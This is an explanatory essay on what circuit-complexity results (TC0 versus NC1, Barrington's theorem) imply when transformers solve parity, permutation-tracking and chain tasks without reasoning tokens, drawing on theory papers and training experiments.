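# What can be inferred when a transformer solves a sequential problem without reasoning tokens

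## What the theorems say and what a test observes

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that process all parts of their input in parallel. In the early 2020s, theorists began to study transformers using circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that ranks problems by the size and depth of the logic circuits needed to solve them. Their best-known result concerns certain step-by-step problems, such as working out where each of five cups stands after a long series of shuffles. If two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1, differ, then no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve such a problem correctly at every length unless it first writes out intermediate steps.

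Yet in tests, transformers often answer problems of this kind correctly and immediately. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about all lengths and all inputs, while a test covers only some. A correct answer can come from a full solution, a partial one, a lookup or a lucky guess, and the difference matters when judging how much a model can work out without visible reasoning.

### One forward pass, and what more tokens add

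A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part scores how relevant the other positions are to each position and averages their vectors, weighted by those scores. The feed-forward part uses a small network to transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass and yields one token.

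A transformer computes all positions in a layer at the same time, but it computes the layers in order because each takes the output of the one below as its input. The number of serial stages is therefore the number of layers, d, whether the question has ten tokens or ten thousand. A longer problem gets more parallel work but no more serial work, which is why long sequential problems are difficult.

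Reasoning tokens allow longer serial computation. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input, and the next forward pass processes it from the bottom layer up. A result that took d layers to compute can therefore be the starting point for another d. With T reasoning tokens before the answer, the longest serial path grows to about (T + 1)·d layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes existing proofs that a transformer of fixed depth can solve the hardest problems in NC1 with a number of reasoning tokens proportional to the input length, and can carry out any circuit of polynomial size with polynomially many.

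An answer longer than one token also adds serial steps. If a model prints a five-token number, the pass that produces the fifth token can read the first four. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022), which contains the main theorem about single forward passes, notes that its formal setup does not cover a model that conditions on its own earlier output. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) closes part of that gap by showing that any constant number T of extra tokens leaves the asymptotic limit unchanged. The proof builds one copy of the circuit for every possible sequence of T tokens, runs all the copies in parallel, and keeps the one whose tokens match what the model would have written.

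That is mathematically correct, but little follows from it about a particular model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and T = 3, the construction needs about 1.25 × 10^14 copies, which the theory treats as a constant. For a real model on inputs of a given length, three more tokens mean three more passes through the layers, so a test of a single forward pass needs an answer that fits into one token.

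### Circuits, TC0 and NC1

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes a simple function such as AND, OR or NOT, and the last gate gives the answer. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, and it corresponds to serial time. For example, the formula (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) computes whether exactly one of two bits x and y is 1. It uses four gates and has depth 3, because the longest path runs through an AND, a NOT and another AND.

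A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so a problem whose inputs can have any length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. The interesting question is how their size and depth grow with n.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve when they may use threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1, for some chosen k. For example, such a circuit can sort n bits so that the ones come first. Output number k should be 1 exactly if at least k of the inputs are 1, so each output needs only one threshold gate, and the depth is 1 for any n. Huang and colleagues list integer multiplication, division and sorting as problems at the level of TC0. People carry out all three step by step, so a sequential human method is poor evidence that the problem itself is sequential.

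NC1 is the class of problems that can be solved by polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows as the logarithm of n. Tracking the shuffled cups is an example. Each shuffle specifies where every cup goes, so two shuffles in a row are equivalent to one combined shuffle. A circuit can therefore combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one shuffle remains. This method is called parallel composition. Eight shuffles take three rounds, and a thousand take about ten. Five cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so combining two shuffles takes constant depth, and the whole computation has depth proportional to log2 n.

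Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because circuits of two-input gates can compute a majority vote in logarithmic depth. No one knows whether every problem in NC1 is also in TC0.

Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B translates any instance of A into an instance of B whose answer settles the original. For example, finding the majority among n bits reduces to sorting them, because the middle bit of the sorted list is the majority. The translation must be easy to compute (here, by a circuit of constant depth), since otherwise it could do the hard part itself.

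A problem is NC1-hard if every problem in NC1 reduces to it, and NC1-complete if it also lies in NC1. The standard example is the word problem for permutations of five objects, which asks whether a sequence of shuffles returns every object to where it started. Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is NC1-complete, a result Huang and colleagues restate. If any NC1-hard problem had a TC0 circuit family, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, because every problem in NC1 could be translated into the hard problem and solved in constant total depth.

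### Why a transformer amounts to a shallow circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a TC0 circuit family can compute anything a fixed-depth transformer can compute in one forward pass. Their main assumption, which they call log precision, is that for an input of n tokens, every value the transformer passes along fits into c·log n bits, for some constant c. That is enough to identify any position in the input (for 1,024 tokens, a position number takes 10 bits) but not to store a long input in a single vector. They regard the assumption as generous because real models use a fixed precision, such as 16 or 32 bits per number, however long the input is.

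The proof uses the fact that a shallow circuit can compute any function of so few bits. If c = 2 and n = 1,024, for example, the function has 20 input bits and so 2^20 possible inputs, about a million, which is n². A circuit can work as a lookup table for the function. It has an AND gate to recognize each possible input, and an OR gate for each output bit that collects the inputs for which that bit should be 1. Together with the NOT gates at the bottom, this makes three levels and roughly n^c gates, no matter how complicated the function is.

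Merrill and Sabharwal then go through a transformer layer piece by piece:

1. The relevance score between two positions depends on two short vectors, so a lookup table of depth 3 computes it. The circuit has a separate table for every pair of positions, all side by side.
2. The scores need a total. No polynomial-size table can handle this, since n scores together have far too many bits, but threshold gates can add n short numbers at some constant depth. Call it s.
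3. Dividing each score by the total and multiplying the result by a vector involves only a few short numbers again, so depth 3 is enough.
4. Adding up the weighted vectors costs another s.
5. The feed-forward network, along with the normalization and the connections that bypass it, works on a few short vectors at one position. That is one more table of depth 3.

One transformer layer therefore becomes a circuit of depth 9 + 2s, and a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)·d, where the extra 3 is for encoding the input. As the input length n grows, the circuit's width grows polynomially and its depth stays the same.

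Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that the circuit family is uniform, meaning that a single program with very little memory can print the circuit for any given input length. Without this requirement, each circuit could have an unrelated answer wired into it, and such families can "solve" problems that no computer program can. Uniformity rules these families out, so the bound applies to transformers as an ordinary kind of algorithm. They attribute the limit to parallelism, which also makes transformers quick to train on a massive scale, and suspect that any equally parallel architecture has a similar limit.

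### The impossibility argument

With these pieces in place the argument is short.

1. Any family of transformers with fixed depth and log precision, answering in one forward pass, computes something in TC0.
2. The task is NC1-hard.
3. TC0 and NC1 are different classes.
4. So no such family is right on every input of every length.

If a family were right on every input, the task would be in TC0 by premise 1. All of NC1 would then be in TC0 by premise 2, which would make premise 3 false.

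The premises differ greatly in how well they are established. Premise 1 is a theorem, but it covers only pure transformers, and some current language models are not pure transformers. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model in which three of every four layers are recurrent, which means they carry a running state from one token to the next. It lists Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H among other models that mix recurrent and attention layers. The recurrent layers in the *Olmo Hybrid* model have a mathematical setting that lets them express tasks of the shuffled-cups type. According to the paper, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear lack this setting. It is therefore worth checking what sort of network produced a quick correct answer before treating that answer as a puzzle for the theory.

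Premise 2 is a theorem for some tasks and false for others. It needs a proof for each task in the exact form the tester uses, because a small change in form can make a hard task easy.

Premise 3 is a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. It is not among the week's new results in complexity theory that Aaronson (2026) covered on November 25 in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*.

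### A theorem with all its quantifiers

Short summaries of such results often omit the words "for every" and "there is", although most of what the results mean depends on them. The chain task of Ran-Milo and colleagues provides an example of a full statement.

A test can arrange 2n points at random into two chains of n points each, with an arrow from each point to the next. The model gets the arrows in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point, and has to name the last point in that point's chain. It can easily reach 50% accuracy by picking at random between the two endpoints, which are the only points with no outgoing arrow. To do better, it has to work out which endpoint is in the same chain as the starting point.

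Ran-Milo and colleagues construct a single-layer transformer that uses reasoning tokens to solve the task with probability arbitrarily close to 1. At each step, it attends to the arrow that leaves the current point and outputs the point where that arrow leads. It reaches the end after at most n − 1 tokens.

The theorems about transformers without reasoning tokens assume log precision and that TC0 ≠ NC1. Under these assumptions, for any fixed depth d there are a chain length n, a distribution over starting points and a positive number c such that every setting of the parameters gives a correct answer with probability at most 1 − c.

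In the theorem, the depth d is fixed before the length n, so n may depend on d. The theorem is compatible with a two-layer transformer failing on quite short chains and a hundred-layer one failing only on enormous ones. It also gives no way to calculate n from d, because the proof is by contradiction. If a family of transformers never failed, the two classes would be equal, so the family must fail at some length (in fact at infinitely many), but the proof doesn't show which lengths.

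Because the result holds "for every setting of the parameters", no amount of training data and no training method would help at the critical length. The proof applies even if the model uses a different set of weights for each length.

The weak part is the number c. The complexity argument shows only that, at the critical length, the model's most probable output is wrong on at least one input. Ran-Milo and colleagues convert this into a bound on the average. If starting points are drawn uniformly, one failing input limits the probability of success to at most 1 − 1/((2n)!·2(n−1)). For chains of ten points, that is a shortfall of about 2 × 10^−20, so a model that was right on all but one of the roughly 2 × 10^19 possible instances would satisfy the theorem. This shortfall is only the minimum that the proof guarantees, and a real model may well fail on a large share of inputs.

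In their abstract, Ran-Milo and colleagues say the task "cannot be solved without Chain-of-Thought" (another name for reasoning tokens). That is a fair summary if "solved" means solved exactly, at all lengths, by a transformer of fixed depth. No one has proved that a model without reasoning tokens will score badly on chains of ten points.

Premise 2, the hardness of the task, comes from a chain of reductions. The last one reduces an ordering problem to finding the end of a chain. The ordering problem asks whether, on a single path, a point t coincides with or comes after a point s. The reduction makes two copies of the path and, in each copy, redirects the arrow leaving t to the point after t in the other copy. This gives two chains of equal length. A walk that follows the arrows from s in the first copy crosses into the second exactly if it meets t, so it finishes at the end of the second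 copy exactly if t coincides with or comes after s. (If t is the last point of the path, there is no arrow to redirect, and the answer is yes anyway.) Anything that can find the ends of chains can therefore answer these ordering questions, and the five-object word problem reduces to them.

### What a tester sees

Someone testing a transformer runs one model, with one set of weights, on a sample of inputs up to some length N, because there are usually far too many to try them all. The result is the percentage of the sampled inputs that the model gets right.

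A score of 100 percent would not contradict the argument, even if the tester had tried every input up to length N. Any function on inputs of N bits has a depth-3 circuit that works as a lookup table, with one AND gate for each of the 2^N possible inputs, followed by an OR gate. Once N is fixed, 2^N is a constant. So one can take any NC1-hard problem, use lookup tables for all lengths up to N, and use circuits of whatever depth is required for longer inputs. Hardness depends on how the circuits grow with input length, so a finite set of lengths doesn't affect it. All three premises can therefore be true while a model answers every question correctly up to N. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their own result applies for "large enough" inputs and leaves open that transformers solve such problems easily when n is small.

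The lookup table settles the logic but it is a poor account of what a model does. For inputs of 100 bits it would need about 10^30 gates, and no network is anywhere near that size. A more realistic way to succeed at limited length is parallel composition. On the chain task it takes the form of doubling. The first round finds, for every point, the point two steps ahead; the second joins these jumps into jumps of four, and ten rounds are enough for chains of 1,024 points. If a transformer could do one round with three layers, then 30 layers would cover chains of that length without a single mistake. If it could do one round per layer, 30 layers would cover about a billion steps, which is more than almost any prompt can hold. The limit would still exist, but no one would ever run into it. (Whether training in fact finds such a solution is a separate matter, and one for experiments.)

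Sampling leaves a second gap. If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 random instances, the usual statistical bound puts its true error rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. For two chains of ten points, that still allows more than 10^16 instances that the model gets wrong. The bound also holds only for instances drawn the same way as those in the test. If the test generator rarely produces difficult instances, the score gives almost no information about them.

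A score below 100% is just as hard to interpret. The theorem predicts that failures appear at some length, but models also fail for reasons unrelated to TC0. For example, a one-layer transformer that may write reasoning tokens can solve the chain task, as the construction above shows. Yet Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that when the training examples almost never start near the end of a chain, reinforcement learning makes essentially no progress as the chains get longer, even with exponential training time. A test can't distinguish this failure to learn an existing solution from the failure of a network for which no solution exists.

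Tests can still provide evidence about the theory. Merrill and Sabharwal propose training a transformer on a problem that theorists believe to be in NC1 but outside TC0, then checking whether it generalizes perfectly to harder instances than it trained on. They write that perfect generalization would be an empirical hint that the problem is in TC0. "Hint" seems right, and may even be a little strong, because perfect scores should be possible for a problem outside TC0 as long as log2 n rounds of composition fit into the model's layers. The hint is stronger when the network is shallow and the inputs are so long that parallel composition no longer fits.

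So a correct answer without reasoning tokens leaves several explanations standing:

- The task was never hard, because a method of constant depth solves it at every length and premise 2 is false.
- The instances were short enough for an exact shortcut, a computation such as parallel composition that has fewer serial stages than the task has steps and is still right on every input of those lengths.
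- The model had memorized the answers during training, or fragments from which it could assemble them.
- The model used a shortcut heuristic, a rule that gives the right answer on many inputs but not on all.
- The test inputs were easy, because the task distribution (the probabilities with which the tester draws instances) seldom produced one that needs the full computation.
- The model had more serial steps than the tester assumed, through a long answer, recurrent layers or reasoning that the tester could not see.
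- TC0 and NC1 are the same class, and the model has learned a method of constant depth that no theorist knows.

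## Parity and other tasks that only look sequential

A model may solve a problem that looks sequential without reasoning tokens because the problem doesn't need many serial steps. Parity is the standard example. A light is initially off, and each 1 in a string of bits flips its switch, while each 0 leaves it alone. The task is to determine whether the light is on at the end.

A light is initially off, and each 1 in a string flips its switch. For the string 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1, the light's states are on, on, off, on, on, off, off, on. Tracking them takes eight steps, each of which depends on the one before. But the order of the flips doesn't affect the final state. The light ends up on if and only if the number of ones is odd, and this string has five.

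Parity depends only on the number of ones, so a shallow circuit can compute it. One row of threshold gates can sort the bits. If five of eight bits are ones, the row outputs five ones followed by three zeros. A final gate adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. An even count would give 0. The depth is the same for any number of bits, so parity is in TC0.

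### A transformer that counts

A transformer can get the count from a single attention step. If a head gives every position the same weight (uniform attention), its output is the average of the bits, which is the number of ones divided by the length. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a complete two-layer network around this idea. The network's input has a marker token before the bits, so the eight-bit example has nine positions, numbered 0 to 8.

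1. In the first layer, a head with uniform attention computes the average, 5/9.
2. Every position i also carries the number i/9. The feed-forward network compares it with the average and sets a flag where the two agree, which happens only at position 5.
3. In the second layer, one head puts extra weight on the odd positions and another on the even ones. The difference between their outputs shows that the flag is at an odd position, so the answer is 1.

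Chiang and Cholak implemented this network, and it made no mistakes on random strings of up to 1,000 bits. It is right only by a hair, though. The signal that separates odd from even shrinks roughly as 1/n², so on long strings the output probability is barely above or below one half. (They show that layer normalization, a standard rescaling step, can restore the confidence.)

Using the number i/n is less realistic, because it depends on the length of the whole input, which a model that reads from left to right does not know in advance. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes i/n but adds a third layer. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a four-layer version with ordinary attention, which also works when each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in language models.

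Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that one layer of fixed size is not enough for parity, so the minimum is two. Their proof uses average sensitivity, the average number of bits in a random input that would each change the answer if flipped on its own. For parity on n bits, that number is n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For a one-layer transformer of fixed size, it grows no faster than about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

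Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, explain more concretely why a simple one-layer model fails at parity on long strings. Attention provides the number of 1s, and the feed-forward network has to turn that count into an answer that flips with every additional 1. Each hidden unit adds only one bend to the output, so a network with h hidden units must fail once the string is longer than h + 1 bits. With 512 hidden units, it fails at 514 bits. This limit doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, but it too can be beyond the lengths tested.

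### Counters, memory cells and shuffles

The counting trick works for any task whose steps can be reordered without changing the result. For example, if each move turns a dial with m positions by some number of notches, the final position is the sum of the moves modulo m. Tracking a memory cell doesn't require a sum, because when each step either writes a value or does nothing, only the last write matters, and attention can pick out the most recent write.

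Shuffles of three objects are a less obvious case because the order in which the shuffles are applied matters. They are equivalent to the moves of a toy train on a circular track with three stations. "Advance" moves the train one station in the direction it faces, and "reverse" turns it around. Three stations and two directions make six states, one for each arrangement of the three objects.

Suppose the moves are advance, reverse, advance, advance, reverse, advance. The first stage counts how many reverses came before each advance. An advance counts as +1 if that number is even and −1 if it is odd. The second stage adds these values modulo 3. Here the sum is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the train is back at its first station. Each stage can process all positions in parallel, and two stages are enough even for millions of moves.

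Tracking four objects takes one more step. The objects a, b, c and d can form two pairs in three ways: ab and cd, ac and bd, or ad and bc. Every shuffle of the four objects also shuffles these three pairings, so the three-object method can track the pairings. That leaves four possible arrangements of the objects, any two of which differ by one of three double swaps, such as swapping a with b and c with d. The order of double swaps doesn't matter, so parity counts can determine which arrangement is correct.

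Mathematicians call a group solvable if it can be split like this into levels, each of which needs only counting once the levels above it are known. All groups of permutations of up to four objects are solvable, but the group of all permutations of five objects is not. Its 120 permutations still divide into even ones (an even number of swaps) and odd ones, which is a parity count. However, the 60 even permutations can't be split into further levels, and the result of combining them depends on their order.

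By Barrington's theorem, as Huang and colleagues restate it, the word problem of every finite non-solvable group is NC1-complete. Elements of a fixed finite group can be multiplied in constant depth if the group is solvable, but no constant-depth method exists for non-solvable groups unless TC0 and NC1 are equal.

Many tasks also include irreversible moves, such as overwriting a memory cell. The Krohn-Rhodes theorem of 1965 covers these tasks too. It shows that any finite-state machine can be built from memory cells and simple groups, which cannot be broken down further. The parts form a cascade, in which each part reads only the input and the states of earlier parts. If all the groups in the machine are solvable, the only parts needed are memory cells and counters. The number of parts depends on the machine's number of states, not on the input length, so the cascade fits into constant depth.

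### What Liu and colleagues trained

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) used this algebra to prove theorems about transformers, then tested whether training finds the solutions the theorems describe. For solvable machines, they proved that a transformer needs only a depth that does not grow with the input, on the order of Q² log Q for a machine with Q states. For the 24 arrangements of four objects, that is roughly 2,600 layers before any constant factor, while parallel composition handles 100 moves in about seven rounds. A constant-depth method can therefore need more layers than parallel composition at every length that anyone tests.

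The experiments used 19 machines, including counters modulo 2 to 8, several permutation groups, nested brackets, and a walker on a line with a wall at each end. The networks were modelled on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had 1 to 16 layers. Each network received random sequences of 100 moves and had to give the machine's state after every move. Training used at most a few million of the more than 10^30 possible sequences, so the networks could not have memorized the answers.

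The best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on all 19 machines. The table shows some of Liu and colleagues' results, as the percentage of states correct.

| Task | Solvable? | Best run, 2 layers | Best run, 7 layers | Best run, 13 layers | Median run, 13 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | yes | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 90.4 |
| Three objects, all permutations | yes | 27.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
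| Four objects, even permutations | yes | 35.4 | 90.9 | 99.7 | 88.2 |
| Four objects, all permutations | yes | 17.6 | 50.8 | 99.9 | 91.0 |
| Five objects, even permutations | no | 23.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Five objects, all permutations | no | 11.8 | 32.8 | 99.3 | 91.2 |

These percentages are per-state accuracies, so a model that scores 99% on sequences of 100 moves still gets one state wrong per sequence on average. The first few states of each sequence also raise the score, because they depend on only a few moves and are easy to get right.

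Seven layers were enough for the even permutations of five objects, while the even permutations of four objects, a solvable group, took ten layers to pass 99%. If the boundary between TC0 and NC1 determined these results, the two five-object tasks would have needed more layers than all the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger group may have been easier to learn because its labels carry more information. At length 100, the number of layers a network needs is weak evidence of which side of the boundary its task is on.

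The median results are just as odd, since a typical 13-layer run did worse on parity than on the even permutations of five objects, even though parity has a two-layer solution.

Liu and colleagues found some evidence about the method used for the walker. A move into a wall has no effect, so a plain sum of the moves gives the wrong position. Their theoretical solution first sums the moves, then finds the last time the walker was at a wall and adds up only the moves since then. In a trained four-layer network, they found first-layer heads with uniform attention and last-layer heads that attended to the most recent wall contact. Liu and colleagues did not work out the method for the permutation groups.

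### Where the count runs out

The solutions were brittle. Liu and colleagues trained networks to compute parity on 40-bit strings in which 0 and 1 were equally likely, then tested them on strings of the same length with different shares of ones. Accuracy fell as the share moved away from one half.

Counting explains this well. If attention supplies the number of ones and the feed-forward network has learned separately which numbers are odd, the transformer has no learned answer for numbers absent from training. At a 95% share of ones, a 40-bit string has 38 ones on average. Fair random bits produce 38 or more with a probability below one in a billion, so training would almost certainly never include such a string. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy was lower for counts of ones that were rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than 40 bits. A recurrent network,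 which updates the switch bit by bit, made no mistakes in either test.

Other papers report similar results. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) kept the input length fixed at 30 tokens and still found that models trained on parity did not generalize to strings with a different number of ones. *ALTA* (2024) compared trained transformers with hand-written parity programs. The transformers behaved like a program that sums the bits and then takes the remainder after dividing by 2. They generalized to somewhat longer strings, but not to strings with more ones than they had seen in training.

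So the trained networks had only part of an exact shortcut. Their method was correct for counts in the usual range but only a heuristic outside it, and a test with fair random bits would rarely reveal its failures.

Later work has qualified some of the theory in the 2022 paper. Liu and colleagues wrote that one layer is enough for parity, which is true for their construction because its feed-forward network gets wider as the input gets longer. Kozachinskiy and colleagues later proved that one layer is not enough if the width is fixed. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) also followed Liu and colleagues' general logarithmic-depth method with one that uses the same weights for all input lengths.

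### A solution can exist without training finding it

For any task, whether some setting of the weights solves it is a separate question from whether training will find such a setting, preferably one that also works on longer inputs. Such a setting clearly exists for parity, but whether training finds one depends heavily on how the training goes.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer transformers on parity and gave them only the final answer for each string. The networks failed at eight bits. There are only 256 such strings, and the largest training set had 65,536 examples, so each string appeared hundreds of times, yet training accuracy stayed between 49.7% and 59.1% across five runs. A network of that size has more than enough capacity to store a table of 256 entries, and the two-layer solution shows it does not need one.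 Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is learning the task.

The two experiments gave the networks very different help, which may partly explain why this result seems to contradict the 2022 results. Liu and colleagues supplied the correct state after every bit, so each string also trained the network on easier problems, such as the parity of its first bit or its first two bits. Altabaa and colleagues supplied only one label per string. They found the same effect in another task, deciding whether a given arrow is in a list. Small transformers failed when they got only the final answer, and mostly succeeded when the query came first and every arrow in the list had its own label. The two parity experiments also had different training budgets, so the labels may not be the whole explanation.

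Altabaa and colleagues favour Hahn and Rofin's account of why parity is so hard to learn from final answers. Hahn and Rofin showed in 2024 that the solutions for a function with high average sensitivity, such as parity, lie in narrow, isolated spots in the space of possible weights. Gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, easily misses them. When the answer was the parity of only two or three fixed positions in a longer string, training did find solutions at every length up to 256, though rarely for the longer strings. This fits the account, because sensitivity is low when most bits don't affect the answer.

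Zhu and Chiang measured a related quantity, the share of all weight settings within fixed bounds that solve a task exactly at length n. In a one-layer model, both reporting the first bit and reporting the bit at a requested position have solutions, but the share stays constant for the first task and shrinks as 1/n³ for the second. After training on strings of up to 51 bits, the networks scored 100% on the first task and about 60% on the second at ten times that length (guessing gives 50%). For parity the share is zero because one layer cannot compute it, so this result does not explain why deeper networks fail.

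Membership in TC0 is a poor predictor of whether a transformer will learn a task. Of the 19 tasks that Altabaa and colleagues compared, 17 are in TC0. At the largest size, small transformers learned only eight of those 17, even though they were trained and tested on the same length. The researchers also trained networks on parity with strings of up to 32 bits, using 27 combinations of network size and positional encoding, and none generalized to longer strings.

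Language models fared no better on this task. Altabaa and colleagues tested five, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and none could reliably give the parity of 128 bits with reasoning switched off. GPT-5 could with reasoning switched on. Parity does not need serial computation, but reasoning tokens can still help because they turn a function that is hard to learn into a series of easy updates. Liu and colleagues saw this too. Their transformers learned the bit-by-bit method and remained accurate on longer strings and unusual counts when they wrote down each state and attended mainly to recent tokens. A gap between a model's scores with and without reasoning tokens is therefore weak evidence that a task is outside TC0.

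### Is the exact task hard?

Parity is in TC0, so a transformer's success at solving it in one forward pass is not evidence about the limits of TC0. The same is true of dials, memory cells, and shuffles of three or four objects. These successes would be possible whether or not TC0 and NC1 are equal. So the first thing to check about any surprising success is whether anyone has proved that the exact task tested is hard.

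The name of a task is not enough for this. Shuffling five cups sounds like the standard NC1-complete problem, but several small changes make it easy:

- If the only moves are rotating the row of cups by one place and reversing its order, just ten arrangements are reachable, and the group is solvable. A single swap of two neighbours, together with the rotation, generates all 120 permutations and makes the task hard.
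- If the question is only whether the final arrangement is an even or an odd permutation of the first, the answer is a parity count, whatever the moves are.
- If every instance has the same small number of moves, the depth that the task needs does not grow, no matter which group is involved.

The last point also applies to questions that chain a fixed number of lookups. Altabaa and colleagues tested a task in which each lookup finds the previous occurrence of the current symbol and moves to the symbol after it. Their small transformers learned one lookup at all lengths, learned two only on strings of eight symbols, and never learned three. Any fixed number of such lookups is in TC0, so the limit in the theorems does not explain the failure on three, though it would be easy to mistake one for the other.

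A recent paper on network design shows how easily the harder and the easier version of a task can end up side by side. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, introduce a recurrent architecture and motivate it with the limits of transformers on the five-object problem. The result that their introduction lists for state tracking is a perfect score on permutations of three objects. That is a fair test of whether the architecture learns to follow a state on longer sequences than it trained on. But the three-object group is solvable, so the score cannot show that the architecture does anything beyond TC0. (A separate argument in the paper, that the architecture can express whatever a non-linear recurrent network can, bears on that question.)

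For tasks made of permutations, standard algebra software can easily compute the group that the allowed moves generate and check whether it is solvable. For other tasks, the tester has to look for a reduction from a known NC1-hard problem to the task in the format being tested. If there is neither a hardness proof nor a known shallow method, the task's status is open, and a correct immediate answer does not contradict any theorem.

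## Tracking five shuffled objects: a hard task at limited length

The hardness proof applies to five cups with unrestricted shuffles, because the word problem is NC1-complete by Barrington's theorem. Small transformers have still learned to solve it for dozens and even hundreds of moves.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that the task is just as hard if every move swaps only two objects, or if the question is only where one object ends up. They also show that tracking a chessboard is hard, by using a rook and four queens to represent the five objects. A fixed series of twelve moves, half of them the opponent's, swaps two of these pieces. The proof needs a notation that gives only the start and target squares of each move. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

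### How shuffles can compute AND

Barrington's proof stores a bit in the arrangement of the cups. It uses 5-cycles, which are shuffles that move all five cups around a single loop. For example, (1 2 3 4 5) moves the cups at places 1 through 4 each to the next place, and the cup at place 5 to place 1. A sequence of shuffles encodes a bit if its overall effect is a chosen 5-cycle when the bit is 1 and no change when the bit is 0.

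Representing a single input bit x takes one shuffle, which applies the 5-cycle if x is 1 and does nothing otherwise. Representing the AND of two bits x and y takes four shuffles. Let α be the cycle (1 2 3 4 5) and β the cycle (1 3 5 4 2).

1. If x is 1, apply α.
2. If y is 1, apply β.
3. If x is 1, apply the reverse of α.
4. If y is 1, apply the reverse of β.

If x is 0, only β and its reverse can occur, and they cancel. If y is 0, the same is true of α and its reverse. If both bits are 1, all four shuffles happen, and they don't cancel because the order of shuffles matters. The cup at place 1 goes to place 2, back to place 1, then to place 5 and finally to place 3. Tracing the other four cups the same way gives the cycle (1 3 2 5 4). Mathematicians call this combination of two permutations and their reverses a commutator.

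So the four shuffles produce a 5-cycle if x AND y is 1, and no change otherwise. This result is also an encoded bit, so it can be an input to another gate. The next gate may need a different 5-cycle, but we can turn any 5-cycle into any other by relabelling the places. This takes one fixed shuffle at the start and its reverse at the end, and both merge with existing shuffles. NOT needs no extra shuffles either. We encode the bit with the reverse of the chosen cycle, then apply the cycle itself at the end, so a 1 gives no change and a 0 gives the cycle. AND and NOT together can express OR.

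Each AND uses each input's sequence twice, so the result is at most four times as long as the longer input sequence. A formula of depth d, not counting NOTs, therefore becomes a product of at most 4^d permutations. For example, (x AND y) AND (z AND w) has depth 2 and takes 16 permutations.

An NC1 circuit has depth at most c·log2 n for some constant c, so 4 raised to the depth is at most n^(2c), which is polynomial in n. (If a gate's output feeds several other gates, copying the gate turns the circuit into a formula of the same depth.) Each permutation in the product depends on only one input bit, so a constant-depth circuit can output the whole sequence in parallel. Every problem in NC1 therefore reduces to the five-object word problem.

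The construction fails with fewer than five cups. With three, the commutator of any two shuffles is a rotation or no change, and the commutator of two rotations is no change, so the encoded bit is lost at the second level of ANDs. With four cups, it is lost at the third. Groups in which repeated commutators always end in no change are called solvable. With five cups, the commutator of two 5-cycles can be another 5-cycle, so the bit can be kept at every level.

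The bound 4^d also means that the theorem implies little about short sequences. A model that tracks 64 shuffles perfectly can, through this translation, evaluate any formula of depth 3, which has at most eight inputs. At 1,024 shuffles, the depth is 5. A network with dozens of layers could plausibly evaluate a formula of that depth, so the theorem doesn't make success at 1,024 shuffles surprising.

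### Few rounds for many shuffles

Parallel composition is an exact shortcut that makes short instances solvable. Merging neighbouring permutations in pairs takes 4 rounds for 16 permutations, 8 for 256 and 12 for 4,096. Each merge is a lookup in a multiplication table with 120² = 14,400 entries. Merging three at a time reduces the rounds for 4,096 permutations from 12 to 8, but needs a table with 120³ = 1,728,000 entries. Merging four at a time would reduce them to 6, but the table would have over 200 million entries.

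In most experiments the model has to give the arrangement after every shuffle, which takes no more rounds than giving only the final one. In each round, every position combines its result with the result from the position just before the stretch of shuffles it already covers. After the first round, each position therefore holds the combined effect of the last two shuffles, after the second round the last four, and so on.

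A transformer needs several layers for each round, at least in the constructions that theorists have written down. The one in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* has 4·log2 n + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up. In each round, attention fetches the neighbour's product and the feed-forward network looks up the combined permutation, while the other layers keep track of positions and erase old values. That makes 21 layers for 16 shuffles, 37 for 256 and 53 for 4,096. With the right weights, a 32-layer model could track 64 shuffles and an 80-layer model 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives about 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.)

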